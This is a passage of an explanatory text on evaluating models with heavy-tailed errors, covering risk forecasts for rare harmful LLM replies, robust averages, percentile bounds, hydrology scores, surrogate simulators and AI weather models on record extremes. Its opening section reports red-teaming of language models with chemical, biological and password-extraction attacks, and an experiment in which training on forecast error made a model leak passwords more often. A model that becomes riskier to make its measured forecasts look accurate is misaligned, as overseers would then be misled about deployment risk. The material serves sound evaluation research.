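Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a $p$ of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent has halved, and a straight line on this scale means that it halves again with each further factor of ten in the number of prompts. The forecast is then $10^{-1.5}$, or 3%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-0.75}$, or 18%, for the worst of 100,000.

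Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared them with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution to $-\ln p$ for all the test prompts, so typical prompts determined the forecast of the tail.

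| Forecast of the worst prompt | Extreme-value method | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. Measuring these errors needs a logarithmic scale because most of the probabilities were tiny. As plain differences in probability, the mean errors were all below 0.02, and a forecast of one in a million for a true risk of one in 100 would have looked accurate. The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence.

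These forecast errors also appear to be heavy-tailed. The extreme-value method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, yet its mean error was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (again on the logarithmic scale). A developer who relies on one such forecast needs to know about those cases, which the mean alone does not show.

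The extreme-value method had a larger advantage over the lognormal fit in forecasting how often prompts would exceed a set probability. Its forecasts were off by about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the lognormal fit. Both methods assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Fitting a line to only ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts were in the test.

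Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is random noise in the highest test scores. The second comes from curvature, when the true tail bends away from the fitted line. The third arises when later use includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

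Their solution is to change the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the deployment results from the test results, and adjust the model to reduce the squared forecast error. In their main language-model experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. Each test set had 44 prompts and usually contained none of the most effective attacks, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. This training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, or the error itself by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

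The benefit was smaller in other settings. For an agent crossing a grid with traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training to improve performance. On the toxic prompts, with training designed to change the model as little as possible, the squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The result on real prompts is probably more representative of practice, because the first two experiments were designed so that the original forecast would usually fail.

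Training on forecast error can also make a model riskier, because an increase in risk can make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum normally block updates that reduce the error this way. In a run without this safeguard, and with a fixed split of the prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

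## Estimating each measure from a limited test set

Any measure calculated from a test set is an estimate, because another set of forecasts from the same model would give a different value. When errors are heavy-tailed, the difference can be large even with thousands of forecasts.

### Standard errors of the mean and median

The *standard error* of an estimate is its standard deviation over many test sets of the same size. For $n$ independent errors,

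$$\text{SE(mean)} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{SE(median)} \approx \frac{1}{2 f(m)\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors and $f(m)$ is their probability density at the median $m$. Large errors increase $\sigma$ and make the mean less precise. They have no effect on the median's precision, which depends only on how densely the errors lie around it.

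| Error distribution | Standard error of mean, 1,000 forecasts | Standard error of median |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on zero | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Exponential | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 23% | 7.9% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | infinite | 2.1% |

Each figure is a percentage of the true mean or median. The mean is more precise for normal and exponential errors, and the median is more precise for the others. For Pareto errors with $\alpha = 1.5$, the variance is infinite, so the mean has no finite standard error. Software will still print one, because the standard deviation of any finite sample is finite.

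### How slowly the mean converges

Suppose errors are Pareto with a minimum of 1 km. Among $n$ of them, the expected number above $x$ is $n x^{-\alpha}$, which equals 1 when $x = n^{1/\alpha}$. The largest error is therefore typically about $n^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the few largest errors determine most of the gap between the sample's total and its expected total, so this gap also grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the typical error of the sample mean:

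$$\frac{n^{1/\alpha}}{n} = n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, the error of the mean shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes $2^3 = 8$ times as much data. With $\alpha = 1.2$ it takes 64 times as much, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

The error of the mean does not become normally distributed either. For power-law tails with a finite mean and infinite variance, *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) gives its limit as a *stable distribution*, which also has a heavy tail. Convergence is slow. In simulations with $\alpha = 1.5$ reported in *Approximation of stable law in Wasserstein-1 distance by Stein's method* (2017), it became clear only at about a million draws.

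Most small test sets give a mean that is too low, because they contain too few of the rare large errors. Suppose Model A's buoy forecasts miss by 100 km 2% of the time and by 1 km otherwise, so the true mean error is 2.98 km. A test of 30 forecasts has a 55% chance of containing no 100 km misses and giving a sample mean of 1 km. One such miss raises the sample mean to 4.3 km. The sample mean is correct on average over all possible test sets only because a minority of them give a value well above the true mean.

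The next table shows the results that would come from simulating a very large number of test sets with Pareto errors and $\alpha = 1.5$. The figures are calculated from the limiting distribution, with corrections for small samples. The true mean is 3 km and the true median is 1.59 km.

| Forecasts per test set | Typical (median) sample mean | Middle 80% of sample means | Sample means below 3 km | Middle 80% of sample medians |
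|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.69 km | 2.22–3.74 km | 70% | 1.46–1.74 km |
| 800 | 2.85 km | 2.57–3.40 km | 69% | 1.54–1.64 km |
| 6,400 | 2.93 km | 2.78–3.21 km | 68% | 1.57–1.60 km |

Each eightfold increase in data roughly halves the range of the sample means. But the share of test sets whose mean is below the true mean barely falls, and its limit is $1/\alpha$, which is 67% for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 83% for $\alpha = 1.2$.

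The mean error can be unstable in a small test set even when the variance is finite. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) ranks distributions by how much extra data steadies the observed mean, and points out that with few observations, a distribution with finite variance can behave worse than one with infinite variance. An evaluator can roughly check the mean's stability by comparing the means of random halves of the test set. Large disagreement is a warning, but close agreement may only mean that the test set contains no very large errors.

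### Why the bootstrap fails

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the test set. It usually draws single forecasts, though the GraphCast team drew whole cyclones. The bootstrap can only reuse errors already in the test set. In the 55% of buoy tests with no bad miss, every resample has a mean of exactly 1 km, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 km to 1 km, although the true mean is almost three times as large.

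A longer test would solve this problem for Model A, whose errors cannot exceed 100 km. For a power-law tail with $\alpha$ below 2, the ordinary bootstrap fails however long the test is, because the largest error always has a substantial effect on the mean. About 37% of resamples leave that error out and 26% include it at least twice, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the size of that one error. Drawing resamples much smaller than the original test set can correct this in theory, but the analyst must estimate $\alpha$ to rescale the interval.

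To measure how often such intervals fail, Pernot generated 1,000 datasets of 5,000 values for each of several tails and used a refined version of the bootstrap to calculate 95% intervals for the average squared value. The intervals started to become unreliable when the tail index of the squared values fell below about 3, although the squared values still have finite variance at that point. In the worst case, with an index just above 1, only 65% of the intervals contained the true value. The problem may be common in practice, since in another 33 sets of materials predictions, more than five in six had squared errors skewed enough to cast doubt on such intervals. Outliers can also make an interval so wide that almost any model passes a calibration test. One of the 33 sets passed for this reason, even though its average squared error was very large relative to its stated uncertainty.

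### What robust averages estimate

Several estimators reduce the influence of the largest errors. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the errors at each end and averages the rest. The *interquartile mean* averages only the middle half. *Median-of-means* divides the errors at random into equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages.

These estimators would all have the same target if the errors were symmetric around a centre. Absolute errors are skewed, so the targets differ. For Pareto errors with $\alpha = 1.5$ and a minimum of 1 km, they are:

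| Estimator | Value it estimates |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 km |
| Trimmed mean, 5% removed from each end | 2.05 km |
| Interquartile mean | 1.67 km |
| Median | 1.59 km |
| Median-of-means, groups of 10 | about 2.3 km |
| Median-of-means, groups of 80 | about 2.7 km |

The median is therefore not a robust estimate of the mean when errors are skewed. With more data, it gets closer to 1.59 km, not to the mean of 3 km. Using it to estimate the total error would give a figure almost half too low, with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. The trimmed and interquartile means are also biased as estimates of the mean, although they describe ordinary performance reasonably well.

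Median-of-means approaches the true mean if the groups grow with the test set. It also limits the chance of a very bad estimate. If the errors have a finite standard deviation $\sigma$, Chebyshev's inequality gives each group of $b$ forecasts at least a 75% chance of an average within $2\sigma/\sqrt{b}$ of the true mean. The median of the group averages can be further away only if at least half of those averages are, which has a probability of at most $e^{-k/8}$ with $k$ groups.

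With 74 groups, this chance is below one in 10,000, and the bound on the distance from the true mean is about $17\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the ordinary mean at that confidence, the same inequality gives a bound of $100\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. At 95% confidence, however, the ordinary mean has the smaller bound, $4.5\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ against $9.8\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Median-of-means is therefore most useful when a badly wrong estimate would do serious harm, but small groups still make it too low.

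If the evaluator can choose the test cases, testing more of them under hard conditions often improves the estimate more than changing the estimator does. In the earlier example, 95% of days are easy, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 km, and 5% are hard, with a standard deviation of 10 km. The true mean error is 1.16 km. A random test of 1,000 days estimates it with a standard error of 0.068 km. If the evaluator instead tests 655 easy days and 345 hard ones, then weights the two averages by 95% and 5%, the standard error falls to 0.028 km. A random test would need about 6,000 days to match that. This method works only if the evaluator knows how common hard days are and can recognise them in advance.

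### Confidence limits for a percentile

Percentiles have confidence limits that do not depend on the shape of the error distribution. Let $q$ be the true 95th percentile of a model's errors. Each independent error has a 95% chance of being below $q$, so the chance that all $n$ errors are below it is $0.95^n$. The largest error is therefore an upper bound for $q$ with probability $1 - 0.95^n$.

The chance that 59 independent errors all fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so the largest error is an upper bound on that percentile with slightly over 95% confidence. With 58 errors the confidence is just under 95%. Bounding the 99th percentile with at least 95% confidence takes 299 errors, since $0.99^{299}$ is 4.95%.

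Nuclear engineers use this rule to study accidents in which a reactor loses coolant. They run a simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and record the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is below the safety limit, they have 95% confidence that at least 95% of accidents drawn in the same way would stay below it. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the mathematics behind the rule in 1941. The rule does not show how hot the remaining 5% of accidents could get, and it does not account for faults in the simulation or in the assumed range of inputs.

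An evaluator with more forecasts can use an error other than the largest. The $k$-th largest error, $x_{(k)}$, is above the true percentile if at least $k$ errors are, so for the percentile with a share $p$ of errors below it

$$P\bigl(x_{(k)} > q\bigr) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}(1-p)^{j}\,p^{\,n-j}$$

A larger test set gives a tighter bound. For Pareto errors with $\alpha = 1.5$ and a minimum of 1 km, the true P95 is 7.4 km.

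| Forecasts | Error used as 95% upper bound on P95 | Typical value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest | 19.4 km |
| 124 | third largest | 13.0 km |
| 1,000 | 39th largest | 8.7 km |

With only 59 forecasts, the bound is valid but typically 2.6 times the true percentile, so a good model could easily fail a test based on it. The tester has to fix the number of forecasts and the rank of the error in advance. If they repeat the 59-forecast test until it passes, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

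The same reasoning gives a two-sided interval for the median and an upper limit on the exceedance rate. For example, the 40th and 61st smallest of 100 errors enclose the true median with 96% confidence. If none of 299 independent errors is above the tolerance, the true exceedance rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

### How few errors determine expected shortfall

Expected shortfall for the worst 1% uses only 10 of 1,000 errors. In a test of 100 forecasts, it is the largest error. For Pareto errors with $\alpha = 3$, the estimate from 1,000 forecasts has a standard error of 21% of the true value, compared with 1.8% for the mean. Matching the mean's precision would take about 133,000 forecasts. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the standard error is infinite.

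One alternative is to report expected shortfall for the worst 5%, which uses 50 errors but describes less extreme failures. Another is to fit a Pareto tail and multiply the estimated P99 by $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which uses more of the data but relies on the fitted tail. An estimated $\alpha$ of 1.7 gives a multiplier of 2.4, while an estimate of 1.3 gives 4.3. With few test cases, it can be hard to tell which value of $\alpha$ is closer to the truth, so the report should include the ten largest errors.

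### River models and clustered errors

All these calculations assume independent errors, but errors for the same storm or flood are usually correlated. If a test has $m$ forecasts per event and the errors within an event have a correlation of $\rho$, the mean of $n$ forecasts is about as precise as the mean of $n/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 20 forecasts for each of 50 storms give a mean about as precise as 95 independent forecasts would. An evaluator can account for the correlation by resampling whole events. For the 59-run rule, the evaluator can take the worst error from each of 59 storms and use the largest as an upper bound on the 95th percentile of a storm's worst error.

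The errors of river models are clustered and very uneven. Newman (2014), in *Hydrometeorological dataset for the contiguous USA*, reports on a model of daily streamflow in 671 US river basins, with about 5,500 days of data per basin for calibration. In the median basin, the worst day contributed 8.3% of the total squared error, the worst 10 days 33% and the worst 100 days 70%. In 15 basins, a single day contributed at least half. A few days could therefore determine both a model's score and the settings its developers chose by minimising RMSE.

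In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) studied the uncertainty in two widely used scores. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency compares a model's total squared error with that of a constant forecast equal to the average flow, and the Kling–Gupta efficiency combines correlation, variability and bias. They found substantial uncertainty in both scores across a large sample of basins, because the squared errors have heavy tails and a few data points can strongly affect the result. In their view, many studies draw conclusions about models without checking this uncertainty. Their software estimates it by resampling whole *water years*, which run from October to September, so that days from the same flood stay together.

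In *On the importance of observation uncertainty when evaluating and comparing models*, Aerts, Hoch and colleagues (2023) later applied this method to a variant of the Kling–Gupta score in 396 British basins. The sampling uncertainty was larger than the difference in scores in 210 basins when they compared one model with and without extra calibration, but in only 53 when they compared two different models.

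In *Technical note*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2025) compared the US National Water Model with 17 simple benchmarks, such as the average flow for each day of the year, in about 4,900 basins. They calculated a range for each score from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its resampled values. In most basins, the ranges for the national model and the best benchmark did not overlap, so they concluded that sampling uncertainty had limited impact on the comparison. In many basins, though, sampling uncertainty still left it unclear which was better.

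These findings are compatible with those of Clark and colleagues, because a score can be uncertain even when the difference between two models is large enough to be clear. Gründemann and colleagues also had up to 37 years of evaluation data per basin, whereas Aerts and colleagues had seven. Resampling seven years gives only a rough estimate of uncertainty, particularly if one flood dominates.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

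Both later studies compare the uncertainty in each model's own score with the gap between the scores. When two models forecast the same cases, estimating the uncertainty of the difference directly is usually better. For example, a severe flood may double both models' errors but change the difference between them very little.

When two models forecast the same cases, the evaluator subtracts one model's error from the other's for each case and analyses the differences. Suppose both models' errors have a standard deviation of 10 km and a correlation of 0.9. The differences then have a standard deviation of 4.5 km, compared with 14.1 km if the models had forecast different cases, so a paired test needs only a tenth as many forecasts for the same precision. If cases are clustered, the evaluator resamples whole clusters and keeps each pair of errors together.

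The median of these differences need not equal the difference between the two medians, as the first section showed, because the middle error of each model can come from a different case. The two comparisons can even favour different models, as in this example with five storms:

| Storm | Model F | Model G | F minus G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 km | 40 km | −30 km |
| 2 | 20 km | 50 km | −30 km |
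| 3 | 30 km | 29 km | +1 km |
| 4 | 90 km | 80 km | +10 km |
| 5 | 100 km | 90 km | +10 km |
| Median | 30 km | 50 km | +1 km |
| Mean | 50 km | 57.8 km | −7.8 km |

Model F's median error is 20 km lower than Model G's, yet G is closer in three of the five storms, and the median of the storm-by-storm differences is 1 km in G's favour. The difference between the medians compares the models' typical errors, while the sign of the median difference shows which model is closer more often. Neither measures the total error, which depends on the mean. An evaluator should decide before the test which comparison matters.

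A paired comparison can also depend on how the cases are weighted. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, tested a new way of setting safety stock, the extra inventory a company keeps in case demand exceeds the forecast, by simulating a consumer-goods company's inventory. The new method supplied 97.4% of all units requested, compared with 96.7% for the company's method. These percentages mostly reflect products that sell in large numbers. When they gave each of the 153 products equal weight, the new method did worse by an average of 0.31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.69 points worse to 0.07 points better.

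### When the errors change over time

Even a precise estimate describes only the period that the test data came from. The safety-stock study set stock levels using forecast errors from 2021 to 2024 and tested them on 2025. Both methods missed the target of supplying 98% of the units requested, mainly because two fast-selling products had unusually large errors. The forecasts did not account for promotions that increased demand for these products. The two products made up only about 5% of demand, by a rough calculation, but about 35% of the total shortage. Without them, the new method would have supplied 98.2%.

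Fernández-Palacios and colleagues attribute the miss to a change in the errors rather than a failure of their method. That is plausible, but one year of data can't easily distinguish a change from a rare event absent from the earlier years. For almost half of the products, their method also used a fitted distribution with a maximum, so it gave any larger error a probability of zero. The team had rejected several heavier-tailed distributions because the resulting stock levels were far beyond the range of past errors. They also left out 21 products whose calculated safety stock was more than a month of sales, so the simulation did not test the method on them.

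A longer history would not necessarily have helped. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña, 2026), an earlier paper on the same company, calculates that estimating a 98% success rate to within 2 percentage points takes 188 restocking cycles, or about three to four years of data. Even this is optimistic, because it relies on a normal approximation. With four failures in 188 cycles, an exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 5.4%. But the errors differed between years. A test rejected the hypothesis that two years had the same error distribution in 44% of comparisons. For 61% of products, the errors became less biased and less spread out over the years, so old data would tend to overstate the uncertainty.

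An evaluator can hold back the most recent period for testing, as this team did, and keep counting exceedances once the model is in use. If a P99 limit is still correct, there is only a 1.8% chance of four or more exceedances in 100 independent forecasts, so a count that high suggests a change. The evaluator should count exceedances separately for each product or region, because two failing products out of 153 could have little effect on the overall rate.

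## Testing a surrogate model before operational use

A surrogate usually works inside a larger computation that calls it thousands or millions of times. A low error on single calls does not guarantee a usable result, because one bad output can ruin a run and small errors can change the inputs to later calls. Testers therefore need to examine complete runs as well as single predictions.

### How errors build up over many calls

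Suppose one bad output ruins a run, as when a surrogate returns a negative density and the simulation crashes. If each call fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ calls is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If one call in 10,000 fails, a run of 10,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure. For 99% of such runs to be free of failures, the failure rate has to be about one in a million.

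Real failures often come in bursts, because a simulation can stay in a difficult state for many steps. If the same failures came in bursts of 100 calls, a run would still average one failed call, but only about 1% of runs would contain any. An evaluator who tests whole runs does not have to assume that calls are independent. By the rule in the previous section, 299 independent runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs contain one. Those runs include about 3 million calls, roughly as many as it would take to show from independent single calls that fewer than one in a million fail.

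When $N$ calls to a surrogate do not affect one another and the user needs only their total, the error in the total is $N$ times the mean error. Suppose a surrogate estimates the energy use of 10,000 buildings, and its estimates are 1 kWh too high for all but one, which is 20,000 kWh too high. The mean error is about 3 kWh and the median is 1 kWh, so the total is about 30,000 kWh too high. If the errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would partly cancel, and the total error would typically be about $\sqrt{N}$ times the RMSE. The one bad building would then matter even more, because it would raise the typical total error from 100 kWh to 20,000 kWh, a factor of 200 rather than 3.

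Neither calculation works when each output becomes the next input, because earlier errors can then grow or fade. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$ and adds a new one:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \text{new error}$$

Suppose that at each step a surrogate multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds a new error. An existing error grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps if $a$ is 1.01, but halves every 69 steps if $a$ is 0.99. A test of single steps measures only the new error, so it cannot distinguish these two surrogates.

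### Chemistry inside a larger simulation

Simulations of gas in space must recalculate the chemistry at every time step, which takes much of their computing time. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* compares four neural-network designs that could do this faster. Two are fully connected and predict the chemical state at a requested time directly. The other two compress the state into a few numbers and calculate how those change. The four datasets describe primordial gas and molecular clouds, each in a basic version and a "parametric" version that also varies the radiation and the share of heavy elements.

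Because chemical abundances in these data span up to 30 orders of magnitude, the study uses logarithmic errors, given here in powers of ten. On the cloud parametric data, the two fully connected designs rank differently on different measures:

| Measure | Plain fully connected network | MultiONet |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative error | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Mean log error | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 99th percentile of log error | 2.80 | 0.83 |
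| Maximum log error | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| Mean log error in repeated use | 0.44 | 0.94 |

The plain network has a lower median relative error than MultiONet, but its 99th-percentile error is a factor of about 630, compared with 7 for MultiONet.

The team tuned the designs for a low 99th percentile error and a short running time. They did not use the maximum error because that would have focused the tuning on a few rare failures instead of good performance in most cases, and because they expected a safeguard to send the worst cases back to the original solver. The maximum is also unstable. On the primordial parametric data, the design with the lowest maximum had a 99th percentile of 3.43, about twice the plain network's 1.74.

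The team calls its choice of the 99th percentile pragmatic and says the application's needs should ideally set the level. Each call on the cloud data returns 37 abundances and a temperature. If errors in those 38 values were independent, 32% of calls would contain at least one error above the 99th percentile. Errors probably cluster in difficult calls, which would lower that share, but it cannot fall below 1%. If its inputs resembled the test data, a simulation with a million cells would therefore have at least 10,000 such calls at every time step.

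The last row of the table comes from a test of repeated use. The surrogate predicted ten time steps, then restarted from its own final state, and repeated this to the end. The ranking reversed, and MultiONet's mean error became twice that of the plain network. A tester who checked only single predictions, even including the tail of their errors, would have picked the design that did worse in repeated use.

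Repeated use also raised the plain network's mean error on the basic cloud data sevenfold, from 0.035 to 0.246. The errors of the designs that compress the state hardly rose on those data, but they were already 1.6 to 1.9. The team suspects that repeated use produces states unlike those in the surrogate's training data, since the error jumps at the start of each new segment. They suggest taking training examples from small simulations that run the real solver, so that the training data include the states that arise in use.

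### Long rollouts of learned simulators

In *Beyond Local Accuracy*, Park, Koric and colleagues (2026) measured how errors grow in learned simulators of fluid flow and chemical reactions. They trained or fine-tuned six models on six datasets, with four amounts of training data for each, giving 144 configurations. Each model started from true data and then used its own predictions as inputs. The score was the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the true values across the grid, so a score of 1 is about as bad as predicting the average value everywhere.

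| Configurations, out of 144 | Frames 10–20 | Full rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 1 | 104 | 53 |
| Score above 10 | 0 | 12 |

The full rollout covered frames 10 to 100 for five datasets and 10 to 55 for the sixth. The error was larger over the full rollout in 140 of the 144 configurations, and the median increase was a factor of 2.04. Park and colleagues treated a score above 10 as a sign of catastrophic failure.

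All 12 failures came from two models, GPhyT and DPOT, after fine-tuning on 16 or fewer example simulations. The short test did little to predict them. On flow past a controlled cylinder, GPhyT with 16 examples scored 0.52 over frames 10 to 20, the second best of the six models, but about a trillion over the full rollout. That one score makes up 95% of the sum of all 144 full-rollout scores and raises their mean to about 8 billion. Once a simulation has diverged this far, the size of the error has no practical meaning, so counting failures is more useful than averaging scores.

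Even this count may be too low, because each score is the median over a set of test simulations, and four of the datasets had only ten simulations each. Four of those ten rollouts could diverge without affecting the median much, so a score above 10 means that about half or more of the rollouts went badly wrong. The 132 configurations that passed may include some that fail in up to 40% of rollouts. The test cases in these four datasets were the five slowest and five fastest flows (those with the lowest and highest Reynolds numbers), so a model could fail on four of the five fastest and still have an ordinary median.

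Park and colleagues call for the distribution of errors across individual test simulations, which would show whether a moderate score reflects gradual decline or a few severe failures. Ten rollouts are too few to rule out frequent failures. Even if all ten succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The growth factor can mislead when reported alone. A seventh model, VICON, which Park and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, had a median growth of only 1.38 because it was already inaccurate in the early frames. Reporting the short-range error, the full-range error and the number of failed rollouts together is much more informative.

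Developers can also choose the wrong version of a model if they judge it on single steps. For five of the six models, the training procedure kept the version with the lowest one-step error. For the sixth, Walrus, it used errors over several steps, and Walrus had the lowest full-rollout error in 16 of 24 comparisons. Even with multi-step selection, Walrus's error grew by a median factor of 2.70.

### Weather beyond the training record

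Surrogates and other learned models may also meet conditions more extreme than any in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI weather models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) on such cases and compared them with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, the team found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the main training period. Any value in 2020 beyond those limits counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the cases tested. Even if their squared errors were ten times the average, they would contribute about 1% of the total squared error, so an overall RMSE barely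 reflects how well the model predicts them.

Over all cases, the AI models had lower RMSEs than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather had lower RMSEs for temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better than every AI model at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

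*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives correlations between records forecast two days ahead and records that occurred. Each place and time counts as 1 if the value breaks the record and 0 otherwise.

| Type of record | HRES with actual records | AI models with actual records | AI models with one another |
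|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Wind | 0.56 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.34–0.40 |

The AI models' forecasts are closer to one another than to the actual weather, which suggests that the models make many of the same errors. Agreement between several models trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Zhang and colleagues checked their design for several possible flaws. HRES also did better in 2018, and it did better when the team judged HRES and the operational versions of two AI models against the same reference data. Testing only on observed records can favour exaggerated forecasts, so the team also selected cases in which the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES still did better.

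Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing the AI models with HRES is unfair because their forecasts represent different things. Training the AI models to minimise squared error makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES is a single physical simulation that can produce an extreme value whenever the physics allows one.

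Suppose temperatures vary normally around their average with a standard deviation of 5°C, and a physical forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3°C. A statistical model whose only input is this forecast minimises squared error by moving it 26% of the way towards the average.

| RMSE | Physical forecast | Same forecast, moved towards the average |
|---|---|---|
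| All days | 3.0°C | 2.6°C |
| Days 15°C above average | 3.0°C | 4.5°C |

Both forecasts contain the same information, yet their ranking reverses on the hottest days. The adjusted forecast is also too low by an amount that grows in proportion to the heat, much like the errors Zhang and colleagues found.

This effect probably does not explain the whole result. It should be weakest at short lead times, when the forecast is most certain, but HRES had its largest advantage there. Zhang and colleagues also tried raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts, which partly compensates for muted extremes, and HRES still detected records better.

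*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different correction. It converts each model's single-number forecasts into the best probability forecasts that the test data allow, and scores those. GraphCast then scored better than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. Because the correction uses the test outcomes, the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, which may be more than a user could extract in practice.

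Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing many possible forecasts, called an *ensemble*. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues thought these models would probably struggle with record-breaking weather too. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead |
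|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if not. The ranges in the middle column cover different lead times. Both AI models beat the physics-based ensemble, even after statistical correction, and station measurements confirmed the result. This is good evidence that AI models are not generally unable to forecast record heat, although it covers only one year and does not cover cold or wind.

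The dispute matters less to someone who already uses a single-number AI forecast. If that forecast is too mild on record days, a warning based on it will be too weak, whatever the cause. The tester should evaluate the output people will use, under conditions beyond the training data.

### Training surrogates on storm-surge peaks

Developers can make a model less likely to underpredict extremes by changing its loss function, the penalty it minimises in training. Campos-Caba, Camus and colleagues (2026), in *Storm surge dynamics in the northern Adriatic Sea*, tested this on storm surges, the rises in sea level caused by wind and low air pressure. They trained models ranging from linear regression to recurrent neural networks on hourly tide-gauge data from Venice and Trieste, using either squared error or a loss designed to capture surge peaks, and compared the results with a detailed physical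 simulation. With the peak-oriented loss, linear regression performed about as well as the advanced neural networks and ran orders of magnitude faster. At least at these two sites, the choice of loss mattered as much as model complexity.

In *A Deep Learning Framework for Extreme Storm Surge Modeling*, Longo, Ficchì and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate of a global surge simulator for New York City. Their loss function penalises underprediction more than overprediction. It combines quantile loss, which rewards forecasting a chosen percentile, with a squared version of that loss. They report that predictions of rare surges improved greatly and overall accuracy stayed high.

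A loss that penalizes low forecasts more than high ones can make forecasts worse on ordinary days when the inputs do not determine the outcome. Suppose the same weather produces a 50 cm surge nine times in ten and a 200 cm surge once in ten. Ordinary squared error gives a forecast of 65 cm. If squared errors count nine times as much when the forecast is too low, the best forecast is 125 cm. The error for the large surge falls from 135 cm to 75 cm, but the error on the other days rises from 15 cm to 75 cm. A flood-barrier operator might accept that, while a port that closes whenever the forecast exceeds 100 cm might not. A test should therefore report errors on ordinary days alongside those at the peaks.

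Longo and colleagues found that, even with the new loss, the New York surrogate was accurate for future scenarios only after further training on historical simulations from the same climate model. A tester should repeat the evaluation whenever the source of the inputs changes.

### Sending difficult cases to the original simulator

A surrogate does not have to handle every case, because the program that calls it can check each case and run the original simulator when the surrogate is likely to be wrong. This is called *fallback*.

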